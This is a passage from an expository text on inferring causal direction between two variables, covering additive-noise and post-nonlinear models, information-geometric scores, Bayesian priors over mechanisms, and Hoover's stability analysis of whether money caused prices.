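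Non-normal noise also helps where conditional independences mislead. In the earlier example with two cancelling paths, the false graph X → Z ← Y had the model Z = 2X + 0.3Y + noise. The noise in this model equals 0.1N_Z − 0.3N_Y, and Y equals 3N_Z + N_Y, where N_Z and N_Y are the true noise terms of Z and Y. If N_Z and N_Y are normal, the model's noise is independent of Y. If they were uniform instead, the model's noise would be uncorrelated with Y but still dependent on it, and a researcher who tested for this dependence would reject the false graph.

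### Curves

In 2008 Patrik Hoyer and colleagues replaced the straight line with a curve, which gives the additive-noise model Y = f(X) + N. A curve can reveal the direction even if the noise is normal. Suppose Y = X² + N, and X takes values on both sides of zero. When Y is large, X is probably close to √Y or −√Y, so its values form two clusters. When Y is near zero, the clusters merge into one. The backward model X = g(Y) + M fails because g(Y) can only shift a cluster, not split it in two.

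The direction is less obvious when the curve is invertible, because X then doesn't split into two clusters. Zhang and Hyvärinen (2012), in *On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model*, derive a condition that must hold if models in both directions fit. Hoyer and colleagues' earlier result for additive noise is a special case. The condition is a differential equation for the log density of X. For a given curve and noise distribution, the equation leaves only three numbers free. An arbitrary distribution of X has infinitely many degrees of freedom, so it would satisfy the equation only by a remarkable coincidence.

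Zhang and Hyvärinen also show that if the noise is Gaussian, both directions can fit an additive-noise model only if f is linear and X is Gaussian too. The linear Gaussian case, where most statistics courses begin, is therefore a poor place to start learning about causal direction.

### Distorted measurements

Whether noise is additive depends on the scale of measurement. If a clerk recorded the exponential of each departure time, the window for a parcel that arrived at the end of the day would be e times as wide as for one that arrived at the beginning. The causal direction would no longer fit an additive-noise model, even though the parcels arrived and left at the same times as before.

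The post-nonlinear model allows for this with a second function:

$$Y = f_2\big(f_1(X) + N\big),$$

where f₂ is invertible and can represent a distorting instrument. To test X → Y, Zhang and Hyvärinen look for two functions l₁ and l₂ that make l₂(Y) − l₁(X) as independent of X as possible. They represent both with neural networks, and then run an independence test on the result.

Even this flexible model doesn't fit the parcels in reverse. It would have to rescale arrival times so that every window has the same width. For departures before 0.5, the windows all start at 0 and end at different times, so the rescaling would have to stretch the region next to 0 to an infinite length, as a logarithm does. But the window from 0.25 to 0.75 would have a finite width, so the widths would not all be the same.

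The extra flexibility does create new cases in which both directions fit. Suppose X is the earlier and Y the later of two times that someone picks evenly and independently between 0 and 1. Given X, the later time is spread evenly from X to 1, and given Y, the earlier time is spread evenly from 0 to Y. Both widths vary, so neither direction fits an additive-noise model. Both fit a post-nonlinear one:

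$$\log X = \log Y + \log U, \qquad \log(1 - Y) = \log(1 - X) + \log V,$$

where U is uniform and independent of Y, and V is uniform and independent of X.

Zhang and Hyvärinen list all five exceptions for smooth densities and functions when the noise can take any value on the number line and its log density has no straight stretches. The two random times fall outside the list because the logarithm of U is never positive. The first exception is the linear Gaussian case, which now covers any two variables that become jointly normal after each is rescaled separately. In the other four, the log density of the noise is a straight line plus either an exponential or a multiple of the logarithm of the sum of a constant and an exponential. The Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extremes such as the worst flood of the year, has a log density of the straight-line-plus-exponential form.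 If the noise belongs to none of these families, or if f₁ isn't invertible, only one direction fits.

These four exceptions were new, and they contradicted a published theorem about separating mixed signals. Zhang and Hyvärinen simulated two of them, and their tests accepted both directions each time.

With more variables, trying every graph soon becomes impractical. Zhang and Hyvärinen propose using conditional independences to find the Markov equivalence class, and then checking, for each graph in it, whether each variable's noise is independent of its parents. They prove that if a graph passes this check and satisfies the Markov condition, all the noise terms are independent of each other. But the first step can find the wrong class. In the example with cancelling paths, the class contains only the false graph, so the check could reject that graph but couldn't find the true one.

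### If the true mechanism isn't additive

Additive-noise models seem to assume that noise in nature is additive. Janzing and Steudel say that this is certainly not true in general, and they defend the method without that assumption. They argue that Y could cause X through some other kind of mechanism and still produce data that fit an additive-noise model from X to Y, but only if P(Y) matched P(X | Y) in a particular way.

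In the parcel table, the match is that the density of Y is always exactly twice the width of the window, so anyone who knows P(X | Y) can work out P(Y). If departures caused arrivals, there would be no reason to expect this. For example, if departures were spread evenly from 0 to 1.5, with the same window for each departure, parcels that arrived at 0.5 would still have departures spread evenly over the next half day. But among parcels that arrived at 0.1, departures just after 0.1 would be five times as common as departures at 0.5. The distribution of sorting times would therefore depend on the arrival time, and the additive pattern from X to Y would no longer hold.

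Janzing and Steudel turn this into an equation for smooth, positive densities. Let h(y) be the logarithm of the density of Y, and k(x, y) the logarithm of the density of X given Y. An additive-noise model from X to Y then implies

$$h''(y) = -k_{yy}(x, y) - \frac{k_{xy}(x, y)}{f'(x)},$$

where the subscripts show which variables k is differentiated by.

The right side contains only P(X | Y) and the slope of f at one value of x, which we can choose. Given P(X | Y), we can therefore reconstruct all of P(Y) from two numbers, the slope of f at that point and the slope of log p(y) at some value of y. If P(Y) is irregular and takes many bits to describe, the two factors share nearly all of those bits. This violates the postulate that causal factors have separate shortest descriptions, so we should reject Y → X.

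The argument does not apply to the linear Gaussian case because two numbers are enough to describe P(Y). In the normal example, P(X | Y) has mean 0.8y and variance 0.2, and the right side of the equation comes to 3.2 − 4/f′. The variance of Y must then be 1.25 if the slope f′ is 1, or about 0.21 if the slope is 0.5. Someone who knows P(X | Y) but not the slope learns nothing about the variance of Y, and the slope takes as many bits to write down as the variance would.

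Janzing and Steudel also prove a version for variables that take the values 0 to m − 1, where m is prime and addition wraps round like the hours on a clock. The factors then share at least the number of bits needed to describe P(Y), minus 2 log₂ m and a constant. With 101 values and 10 patternless bits for each probability, P(Y) would take about 1,000 bits to describe, and the factors would share all but about 13 of them, ignoring the constant. A weaker bound holds when the noise is only nearly independent of X, which is all that anyone can establish from a finite sample. The amount of shared information a researcher can show this way grows only logarithmically with sample size.

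This defence lets researchers use the additive-noise model without believing that most mechanisms are additive, but it depends on P(Y) being complicated. The parcels therefore provide only weak evidence, because the density of their departure times is a simple shape with four corners. The argument also counts only against Y → X, so a confounder could still have produced the pattern.

### When there is no noise

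If Y = f(X) exactly and f is invertible, both directions fit perfectly and leave no errors to examine. The information-geometric method instead compares the shape of the function with the distribution of the cause.

Let f rise from 0 to 1 as X goes from 0 to 1. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen treat P(X) and f as independent if the density of X is uncorrelated with the slope of f across the interval. Where f is nearly flat, it maps a wide range of X to a narrow range of Y, so values of Y are concentrated there. The inverse function is steep in those places, so the density of Y tends to be high where the slope of the inverse is high.

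If Y = X² and X is uniform on [0, 1], the density of X is 1 everywhere, so it can't be correlated with the slope of the function, 2x. The density of Y is 1/(2√y), which is also the slope of the inverse function √y. Both equal 5 at y = 0.01 and about 0.56 at y = 0.81.

The average logarithm of the slope turns this into a score. Forwards it is

$$\int_0^1 \log(2x)\,dx = \log 2 - 1 \approx -0.307.$$

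In the backward direction, each slope is the reciprocal of the forward slope at the same point, so the score is +0.307. This score is the average log slope of the inverse over the values of Y, weighted by how often each value occurs. Over evenly spaced values of Y, the average is −0.193. The difference of 0.5 is the covariance between the density of Y and the log slope of the inverse, so the two are positively correlated. In the forward direction, the corresponding difference is zero.

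The sign of the score is informative for other functions too. Since f rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of length 1, its average slope is 1. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the average log slope over evenly spaced points is at most zero, and it's below zero unless f is a straight line. If the density of X is uncorrelated with the log slope, weighting the points by that density doesn't change the average. The causal direction is then the one with the negative score.

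The method depends on the independence assumption. Suppose X has density 2x, so that it tends to fall where the function Y = X² is steep. Y is then uniform, the forward score is +0.193, and the method gives the wrong direction, Y → X. More data wouldn't help, because a uniform cause Y with effect X = √Y would produce the same joint distribution.

The scores also depend on the variables' scale. Recording Y in centimetres instead of metres multiplies every slope by 100, which adds 4.6 to the forward score and subtracts 4.6 from the backward one. Rescaling both variables to run from 0 to 1 removes this problem, but a single extreme observation can then change the scale.

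### Testing both directions

The usual LiNGAM software fits a straight line in each direction, measures how strongly the errors depend on the predictor, and reports the direction with the weaker dependence. It reports a direction however badly both lines fit. Prakash, Xia and Erosheva (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery*, propose testing each direction separately. The hypothesis for X → Y is that a function of the assumed kind fits and that its errors are independent of X, and the hypothesis for Y → X is the same with the variables exchanged. The two tests have four possible outcomes:

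| | Y → X not rejected | Y → X rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **X → Y not rejected** | No conclusion; too few data, or both directions fit | X → Y |
| **X → Y rejected** | Y → X | No conclusion; the model is probably wrong |

This limits the risk of error if the assumed model is right. The researcher can choose the wrong direction only by rejecting the true one, which a test at the 5% level does in about 5% of samples.

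Prakash and colleagues simulated data in which X causes Y, with 100 data sets of 3,000 observations for each setting. They compared their tests with DirectLiNGAM, a common version of the standard method:

| Simulated relationship | DirectLiNGAM correct | Tests correct | Tests inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, clearly non-normal noise | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Line, slightly non-normal noise | 96% | 70% | 30% |
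| Line, everything normal | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| Moderate curve (power of 1.5) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Strong curve (power of 3) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The most worrying results are for curves, where DirectLiNGAM chose the wrong direction every time. Fitting a line to a curve leaves errors that depend on X even in the true direction, and here that dependence was stronger than in the reverse direction. Researchers often check such a result by bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis on random resamples of the data, but in these simulations all the resamples supported the wrong direction. Bootstrapping didn't reveal the mistake because it measures how stable an answer is, and a wrong model can give the same wrong answer on every resample.

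The tests' caution is a drawback when the noise is only slightly non-normal, because they gave no answer in 30% of cases while DirectLiNGAM was wrong in only 4%. But noise can be as close to normal as we like, so no fixed sample size is enough for every case. Konstantin Genin and Conor Mayo-Wilson, whose work Prakash and colleagues cite, show that useful guarantees are still possible if a method may return no answer or change an earlier one.

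The tests gave similar results for a post-nonlinear model with a logarithm inside and a hyperbolic tangent outside. With the correct functions, they identified the correct direction every time. When a straight line replaced either function or both, they rejected both directions every time. There is no general proof that they would detect every wrong outer function, because the underlying test was designed for additive noise.

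Rejecting both directions doesn't show which assumption failed. The tests rejected both directions for a year of daily temperature and ozone measurements from Switzerland, which look roughly linear on a plot. Daniela Schkoda and Mathias Drton had found that a linear model becomes tenable for these data if it includes one confounder, so the shape of the function may not have been the problem.

### Models that are slightly wrong

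Hardly any real relationship is exactly linear, so with enough data the tests would reject both directions almost every time. In a second paper, *Causal Discovery via Statistical Power (CDSP)* (Prakash, Xia and Erosheva, 2026), the same researchers try to infer the direction even when the model is somewhat wrong.

For each direction, they calculate how far the measured dependence exceeds the threshold for rejection, and divide by the standard deviation of that measurement. They then choose the direction with the lower result. Their reasoning is that a line fitted in the true direction has only the wrong shape, while a line fitted in the reverse direction has the wrong shape and also errors that would depend on the predictor even if the shape were right. The second failure should be easier to detect. They simulated curves of increasing strength, again with 3,000 observations in each data set:

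| Power of the curve | CDSP correct | DirectLiNGAM correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (straight line) | 100% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.4 | 88% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 57% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% |

DirectLiNGAM went from always right to always wrong as the power rose from 1.2 to 1.25, a change in the curve that would be hard to see on a plot. CDSP's accuracy declined more gradually. On 100 real pairs of variables, CDSP chose the wrong direction for 38 and LiNGAM for 56.

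Prakash and colleagues prove that CDSP finds the true direction with near certainty in large enough samples, provided that the reverse direction departs further from its hypothesis than the true direction does, relative to the sampling variation. At a power of 1.5 this condition holds, and tripling the sample to 9,000 raised the accuracy from 57% to 65%. At a power of 3 the condition fails, so a larger sample would make the method more likely to choose the wrong direction. A researcher can't tell from the data whether the condition holds, because they can estimate both departures but can't say which should be larger without knowing the causal direction. Prakash and colleagues reply that such severe curvature is usually obvious on a plot, so they recommend the method only for mild and moderate departures from the model.

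## What happens when independence is written as a prior over mechanisms?

Linear and additive-noise models reveal a direction because they exclude most joint distributions, and the true distribution may be among those excluded. A Bayesian can instead let both directions express every joint distribution, but state beforehand which values of each mechanism are more plausible. This prior can favour one direction even in the disease and test example, where both factorisations fit perfectly.

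### Independent beliefs

A prior is a probability distribution over the unknown numbers in a model, and it describes what someone believes about them before seeing the data. For D → T, the unknown numbers are the prevalence p = P(D+) and the two rates of positive results, a = P(T+ | D+) and b = P(T+ | D−). The prior is separable if its density is a product of one part for each mechanism:

$$\pi(p, a, b) = \pi_1(p)\,\pi_2(a, b).$$

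Someone with a separable prior would not change their mind about the test after learning the prevalence. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (Dhir, Power and van der Wilk, 2024) uses this as the Bayesian form of the independence of mechanisms. It cites the causal de Finetti theorem (Siyuan Guo and colleagues, 2022) as the most direct argument for it.

Weak exogeneity holds for both factorisations of an unrestricted table. Separability is a stronger condition, and a prior that is separable for one factorisation usually isn't separable for the other.

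Geiger and Kern (2025) show in *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* that if the prior is separable, the posterior is too. They also confirm that observations of the cause alone don't improve estimates of the mechanism. A survey of a million untested people could determine the prevalence very precisely, but we would learn nothing about the test from it.

### Averaging instead of maximising

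The most common way to fit a model is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameter values that make the data most probable. Suppose a hundred people divide exactly as in the original table, with 9 ill and positive, 1 ill and negative, 18 healthy and positive, and 72 healthy and negative. For each direction, the maximum-likelihood values are then the probabilities in its factorisation of that table. Both sets of values make the data equally probable, so maximum likelihood can't distinguish the two directions.

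The marginal likelihood, or evidence, is the probability of the data averaged over the whole prior:

$$P(\text{data} \mid D \to T) = \int P(\text{data} \mid p, a, b)\,\pi(p, a, b)\,dp\,da\,db.$$

If we consider the two directions equally likely before seeing the data, the ratio of their marginal likelihoods gives the odds afterwards. Dhir and colleagues choose the direction with the larger marginal likelihood, and *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* uses the same rule.

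The integral is easy for two binary variables X and Y if the three parameters are independent and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of people with X = i and Y = j. A dot means a total, so $n_{1.}$ people have X = 1 and $n_{.1}$ have Y = 1, out of N altogether. Because the prior is a product, the integral for X → Y splits into three integrals of the form

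$$\int_0^1 t^k (1-t)^m\,dt = \frac{k!\,m!}{(k+m+1)!}.$$

Multiplying them gives

$$\frac{n_{1.}!\,n_{0.}!}{(N+1)!} \cdot \frac{n_{11}!\,n_{10}!}{(n_{1.}+1)!} \cdot \frac{n_{01}!\,n_{00}!}{(n_{0.}+1)!} = \frac{n_{11}!\,n_{10}!\,n_{01}!\,n_{00}!}{(N+1)!\,(n_{1.}+1)(n_{0.}+1)}.$$

The result for Y → X is the same except that the last two brackets contain the totals for Y. Nearly everything cancels in the ratio:

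$$\frac{P(\text{data} \mid X \to Y)}{P(\text{data} \mid Y \to X)} = \frac{(n_{.1}+1)(n_{.0}+1)}{(n_{1.}+1)(n_{0.}+1)}.$$

Now let X be the disease and Y the test. For the hundred people, the ratio is (28 × 74) / (11 × 91) = 2.07, so the evidence favours the true direction by about two to one. With a thousand people in the same proportions, the ratio is 2.18, and as the sample grows it tends to (0.27 × 0.73) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 2.19. Unlimited data would therefore raise the probability of D → T from 50% to only 69%.

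During the epidemic, half of the people are ill and 55% test positive. For a hundred people, the ratio is (56 × 46) / (51 × 51) = 0.99, which slightly favours the wrong direction. More data wouldn't correct this.

With these flat priors, the variable with the more uneven split is always more likely to be the cause. This is because P(Y = 1) = pa + (1 − p)b is an average of a and b, and averages tend to lie closer to the middle than the numbers being averaged. Before any data arrive, the standard deviation of P(Y = 1) is 0.24, compared with 0.29 for P(X = 1). A split of 10 to 90 is therefore more typical of a cause than of an effect. In the epidemic, the disease splits evenly, which counts slightly against it being the cause.

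### Why more data don't help

As data accumulate, the likelihood becomes negligible except near the true table. Both directions can express that table, so the ratio comes to depend only on how much prior density each direction places there. If the prevalence is 1%, all values of a correspond to cell probabilities between 0 and 0.01, so the prior density for D → T is high in that small region. In general, that density is 1/(p(1 − p)). The density for T → D is 1/(q(1 − q)), where q = P(T+), and dividing the first by the second at the true table gives the limit of 2.19.

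Dhir and colleagues describe their approach as a variant of minimum description length. In those terms, the limit is about 1.1 bits, which agrees with the earlier conclusion that a single medical table contains almost no evidence of causal direction.

In *The relative value of interventional and observational samples*, Lungu, Dhir and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for two linearly related normal variables with unknown noise variances. The odds between the directions converge to a ratio of prior densities, once both densities are converted to refer to the same joint distribution. The limit can favour one direction, but they warn that this doesn't make the direction identifiable, because a researcher who doesn't know the true parameters can't tell whether the limit should favour the true direction or the other one.

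In the same linear model, however, Lungu and colleagues show that adding experiments makes the probability of the true direction approach 1 exponentially fast. For the medical test, suppose plentiful observations have already established the joint distribution, and someone prints "positive" on the reports of a hundred people chosen at random. If 10 of them are ill, the result favours D → T by more than three million to one, because T → D predicts that a third of them would be ill.

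### Priors that treat both directions alike

The flat prior on p, a and b isn't flat over tables. Someone might instead consider all tables equally likely, which means using a Dirichlet distribution with all four parameters equal to 1. The Dirichlet is a standard prior for probabilities that sum to 1, with a density proportional to

$$\prod_{i,j} \theta_{ij}^{\alpha_{ij}-1},$$

where the θs are the cell probabilities and the αs are positive parameters. When every α is 1, the marginal likelihood is

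$$\frac{3!\,n_{11}!\,n_{10}!\,n_{01}!\,n_{00}!}{(N+3)!}.$$

The marginal likelihood depends only on the four cell counts, so it is the same for both directions, and the evidence ratio is exactly 1 for every data set.

This prior is still separable. The test's two rates keep their flat priors, independent of each other and of the prevalence. Only the prior for the prevalence changes, from flat to 6p(1 − p), a low hump centred on 50%. The factor p(1 − p) cancels the 1/(p(1 − p)) that made the two directions differ, so the reverse parameters have the same priors, with P(T+) in place of the prevalence.

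Geiger and Heckerman (1997), in *A Characterization of the Dirichlet Distribution through Global and Local Parameter Independence*, prove that few other priors have this symmetry. If p, a and b are independent of each other, the three reverse parameters are also independent of each other, and the prior density is positive everywhere, then the prior over the table must be a Dirichlet distribution. They prove this by writing the density in both orders, setting the two expressions equal and differentiating until only one form remains. The theorem also covers variables with more than two values.

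Separability is a slightly weaker requirement, because it lets beliefs about a depend on b. Geiger and Heckerman find that separability allows more priors for two binary variables. A Dirichlet density multiplied by any suitable function of the odds ratio remains separable in both directions. The odds ratio compares the odds of a positive test among the ill with the odds among the healthy, and here it is (0.9/0.1) / (0.2/0.8) = 36. Comparing the odds of illness among people with positive and negative tests also gives 36. The odds ratio can therefore be computed from P(T | D) alone or from P(D | T) alone, so a function of it doesn't link the two factors in either factorisation.

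For normal variables, the counterpart of the Dirichlet is the normal-Wishart distribution, a standard prior for their means and the inverse of their covariance matrix. Suppose that, for every ordering of the variables, the parameters of each variable's regression on its predecessors are independent of the parameters of the other regressions. Geiger and Heckerman (2002) prove in *Parameter Priors for Directed Acyclic Graphical Models* that the prior must then be normal-Wishart if there are three or more variables, all directly related. With only two variables, some other priors also satisfy this assumption, and we need a further independence condition to rule them out.

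### Why early researchers wanted a tie

Geiger and Heckerman were working on programs that learn DAGs from data, and they read a DAG as a list of conditional independences. On that reading, D → T and T → D are the same hypothesis, so a method that scored them differently would be inconsistent.

They also made these assumptions because the number of DAGs grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables, so nobody can write down a separate prior for each. Under the assumptions, a prior for one complete graph determines the priors for all other graphs, and Markov equivalent graphs have the same marginal likelihood.

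In 1997 they thought it often reasonable to use the same prior for equivalent graphs, even when the arcs were causal. In their 2002 paper, they wrote that equivalent graphs need different priors "when arcs have a causal interpretation".

But a Dirichlet prior can't express some ordinary knowledge. It has a single equivalent sample size, which is the number of imaginary people whose data would justify the beliefs. Suppose a manufacturer has tried a test on a thousand ill people, but nobody has any idea how common the disease is. A Dirichlet prior that treats the detection rate as known from a thousand ill people must also treat the prevalence as known from at least a thousand people. Geiger and Heckerman accept that their independence assumptions are inappropriate in such cases. If mechanisms are separate, such cases should be common, because those who study a test and those who survey a population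 often work separately.

### When the evidence can't always be equal

Dhir and colleagues use the same mathematics to try to infer causal direction. They consider two models that can express the same joint distributions, each with a prior that is separable for its own factorisation. They prove that the models can assign equal marginal likelihood to every data set only if each prior is also separable for the other factorisation.

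The proof uses a 1955 theorem by Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage, which implies that the probabilities a model assigns to data sets of every size determine its prior over joint distributions. If the X → Y and Y → X models assigned the same probability to every data set, they would therefore have the same prior over joint distributions. Rewriting the X → Y model's prior in terms of P(Y) and P(X | Y) would then give the Y → X model's prior, which is separable by assumption.

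The flat priors fail this condition. Let r = P(D+ | T+) and s = P(D+ | T−). In terms of the reverse parameters, the prior for D → T has density

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{p(1-p)}, \qquad \text{where } p = qr + (1-q)s.$$

This is not a function of q times a function of r and s, because the prevalence p depends on all three. Someone who held this prior would therefore change their beliefs about one reverse factor after learning the other. For example, if they learned that 99% of tests were positive, they would think it more likely than before that the share of ill people among those who tested positive was close to 0 or 1.

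The theorem guarantees that some data sets will favour one direction, but not that they will favour the right one. To find out how often the method errs, Dhir and colleagues first assume that the data really come from the two models and their priors, with each direction equally likely. The probability of choosing the wrong direction is then

$$P(\text{error}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \text{TV}),$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions over data sets. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any collection of data sets. If the models assign the same probabilities to everything, TV is 0 and the method is no better than tossing a coin. If no data set is possible under both models, TV is 1 and the method never errs.

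In the binary example with unlimited data, the method chooses the variable with the more uneven split as the cause, so it is right when the effect's probability q is closer to one half than the cause's probability p. For a given p above one half, this happens with probability 2 − 1/p. Averaging over p gives 2 − 2 log 2, or 61%. The method therefore chooses the wrong direction 39% of the time, even though every assumption is correct. The distance between the models is only 0.23.

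Models of continuous variables can distinguish the two causal directions much better. Dhir and colleagues treat the effect as an unknown smooth function of the cause and a hidden noise variable, plus normally distributed noise. Their prior is a Gaussian process, which is a distribution over functions. They drew 100 data sets of 1,000 observations each from their models and estimated the probability of error at about zero, with a standard error of at most 0.05. Data sets from the two directions differ because the assumed direction affects which variable tends to form several clusters once the other is known. The two priors overlap heavily for a binary table because only three numbers describe it, whereas distributions over functions can differ in many more ways.

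For this model, Dhir and colleagues only partly prove that the prior is not separable in reverse. They show for one common kind of Gaussian process that one reverse factor depends on the hidden variables of both mechanisms, and argue that the other almost certainly does too. The model's marginal likelihood has no exact formula, so they approximate it. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2024) applies the same principle to larger graphs, and warns that choosing simpler models to make the calculation easier can lead to wrong ones.

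### Does the answer come from the prior?

If both directions fit the data equally well, any preference between them must come from the priors. The survey *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) warns that such a preference can be an accident of how a researcher chose the parameters rather than evidence about causes.

The binary example shows how serious this can be. The priors for the effect given the cause stay flat, while the prior for the cause's own probability varies from row to row and is the same in both directions. The first two columns of numbers give the evidence ratio for D → T over T → D with unlimited data. The last column shows how often someone who assumes a flat prior would choose the wrong direction if the probabilities of causes in nature followed the density in that row.

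| Density of the cause's probability p | Ratio, original table | Ratio, epidemic | Errors when assuming a flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.19 | 0.99 | 39% |
| 6p(1 − p), a low hump | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 30p²(1 − p)², a higher hump | 0.46 | 1.01 | 56% |

All three priors are separable, but for the original table the first favours the true direction, the second favours neither, and the third favours the wrong direction. Independence between the mechanisms is therefore not enough to choose a direction. We also need to know something about which prevalences and tests are common.

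Dhir and colleagues reply that every method for inferring causal direction from a single joint distribution depends on assumptions of this kind. Requiring additive noise amounts to giving all other mechanisms a prior probability of zero. A prior that only makes some mechanisms less likely than others is a milder assumption, and a researcher may prefer a small chance of error under a realistic model to a guarantee under an unrealistic one. They also prove that the true probability of error differs from the calculated one by at most half the sum of two distances. Each is the distance between the assumed and true distributions over data sets for one causal direction. The calculated probability of error is therefore close to the true one when the priors are nearly right.

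This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that other methods avoid assumptions, but the bound still allows large errors. If nature followed the higher hump and the researcher assumed a flat prior, each distance would be about 0.29 with unlimited data. The calculated error would be 39%, so the bound would allow a true error of up to 68%. The true error would be 56%.

For normal variables related by a straight line, Dhir and colleagues decline to use the prior to choose a direction. A prior other than the normal-Wishart could favour one direction, but the preference would depend on the variables' variances, so changing a unit of measurement could reverse it. They recommend rescaling every variable to have mean 0 and variance 1. With the same prior for both directions, the evidence for each is then always equal, as it should be when the joint distribution fits both equally well.

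Data can contradict a hard restriction, as when tests reject an additive-noise model in both directions, and their reply leaves out this advantage. A flexible model fits almost any data in both directions, so a poor prior can go unnoticed. For example, one medical table contains a single prevalence, which can't show whether prevalences in general follow a flat or a humped distribution. Checking that requires tables from many populations.

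## What do changes between populations or periods reveal?

A single population has one prevalence and one set of error rates, so a researcher needs several populations to see whether these vary separately. In the earlier example, the epidemic and the new test kit each changed one factor of the causal factorisation but both factors of the reverse one. A researcher who doesn't know the causal direction can compare several environments (populations, places or periods with their own joint distributions) and look for the factorisation whose factors change one at a time.

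### Did money cause prices?

When the stock of money grows, prices usually rise. Monetarists such as Milton Friedman concluded that money causes prices, while other economists argued that bank deposits, a large part of the money stock, respond passively to the rest of the economy. Hoover (1991), in *The causal direction between money and prices*, asks whether the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, can control prices by controlling the stock of money, if it can control that stock at all.

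Let M be the stock of money and L the price level. Their joint distribution has two factorisations:

$$P(M, L) = P(M)\,P(L \mid M) = P(L)\,P(M \mid L).$$

As long as policy and institutions stay the same, all four factors stay the same too, and the data can't favour either order. Hoover's method relies on the times when something changed. Suppose that money does cause prices, and that

$$L = aM + \varepsilon, \qquad M = b + \nu,$$

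where ε and ν are independent normal noise terms with mean 0 and variances σ²_ε and σ²_ν. Then b and σ²_ν describe how the money stock comes about, while a and σ²_ε describe how prices do. P(M) depends only on the first pair of numbers and P(L | M) only on the second. The reverse factors mix them. P(L) has mean ab and variance a²σ²_ν + σ²_ε, and the slope for predicting M from L is

$$\frac{a\,\sigma^2_\nu}{a^2\sigma^2_\nu + \sigma^2_\varepsilon}.$$

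If a and both variances equal 1, this slope is 0.5. A new monetary policy that tripled the variance of money would raise it to 0.75, even though price-setting had not changed. The slope for predicting prices from money would still be 1.

The same reasoning gives the pattern for a change in the price process, such as price controls, and for a world in which prices cause money:

| | Money causes prices; money process changes | Money causes prices; price process changes | Prices cause money; money process changes | Prices cause money; price process changes |
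|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(M) | changes | stable | changes | changes |
| P(L given M) | stable | changes | changes | changes |
| P(L) | changes | changes | stable | changes |
| P(M given L) | changes | changes | changes | stable |

When a conditional distribution stays stable between populations or periods, its stability is close to what econometricians call super exogeneity. But Hoover also treats instability as evidence, along with how the marginal distributions behave.

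### Quiet years and disturbed ones

Hoover began with a chronology of American economic policy from 1950 to 1985. It showed no obvious important intervention in either process from the start of 1954 to mid-1966. This quiet period followed the Korean War and its controls on wages, prices and credit, and ended just before the "credit crunch" of 1966, when the Federal Reserve drove up interest rates. Later years brought President Nixon's price controls, two oil shocks and several changes in how the Federal Reserve conducted policy.

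Hoover then estimated the distributions in the table by fitting eight regressions to the 50 quarters of the quiet period. Four predicted consumer prices, with or without money as a predictor, and four predicted bank deposits, with or without prices. Hoover fitted each combination with and without interest rates, and added other variables, such as wages or national income, where they helped. (Including a measured common cause among the predictors stops it from confounding the relationship.) All eight regressions had stable coefficients within the quiet period.

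Hoover then extended each regression one quarter at a time, backwards to 1950 and forwards to 1985. At each step he ran Chow tests, which check whether a regression has the same coefficients in two periods.

As Hoover extended the data backwards, all four price regressions broke down in 1951 and 1952, around the introduction and removal of the wartime price controls. This suggests that the price process changed. If prices cause money, P(M | L) should have stayed the same through that change and P(M) should not. None of the 16 quarter-by-quarter tests rejected stability for the regression of money on prices without interest rates. When Hoover also removed prices, 2 of the 16 tests rejected it. Chance alone would produce about one rejection, but a second test of this last regression, which compares the quiet period with all the added quarters together, also rejected stability once the data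 reached back to the third quarter of 1951. Money regressions that included interest rates were unstable with or without prices, and Hoover links this to the controls on credit.

Going forwards, all four money regressions had broken down by the third quarter of 1967, which suggests a change in the money process. Hoover found no single event that clearly explained it. One candidate is the legal ceiling on the interest that banks could pay, which had rarely mattered before the credit crunch but constrained banks most of the time afterwards. If prices cause money, P(L) should have survived this change and P(L | M) should not. The price regressions first failed the second test at these dates:

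| | Money among the predictors | Money left out |
|---|---|---|
| With interest rates | third quarter of 1970 | second quarter of 1973 |
| Without interest rates | first quarter of 1967 | third quarter of 1973 |

The price regressions that left out money stayed stable until 1973, when a boom in commodity prices and then the oil shock disturbed the price process itself. In the money regressions, nearly all the coefficients were steady after 1969 if prices were among the predictors, but most of them drifted if prices were left out, with the largest shift around the oil crisis of 1974.

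Hoover concludes that, on balance, prices caused money and not the reverse. This contradicts strict monetarism but not the long-run correlation that monetarists point to, since causation in either direction would produce it. Money might still affect prices indirectly, for example through national income. The evidence is suggestive but not decisive. Hoover calls part of it far from dramatic, and the conclusion combines many overlapping tests without an overall error rate.

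Hoover considers whether prices help to predict money only because the Federal Reserve watches inflation and adjusts the money supply. If so, he argues, the Federal Reserve's own instruments should predict deposits better than prices do, because it can adjust the money supply only through them. But adding bank reserves and the interest rates that it influences most directly did not significantly improve the money regressions.

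### What the history is for

Hoover needed the chronology as well as the tests to reach this conclusion. A regression can break down because it had the wrong form from the start, and a correct one should be stable in a quiet period, so Hoover had to know which years were quiet. Hoover also had to know whether each disturbance affected money or prices to decide which regressions to compare.

The economist Christopher Sims doubts that history supplies many such disturbances. On Sims's view, most apparent changes of regime are just events within one larger and more stable regime. Hoover accepts this for routine decisions, such as resetting an interest rate, but argues that some policy changes are too rare for anyone to treat them as draws from a known distribution. No simple test could settle the disagreement. (Rational expectations add a further complication, since a price relation may shift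 when people anticipate a new policy.)

In principle, though, we don't need to know beforehand which process changed. Each column of the stability table has exactly one stable distribution, and no two columns have the same one. If only one process changed, finding the stable distribution would therefore reveal both which process changed and which variable was the cause.

### Counting the changes

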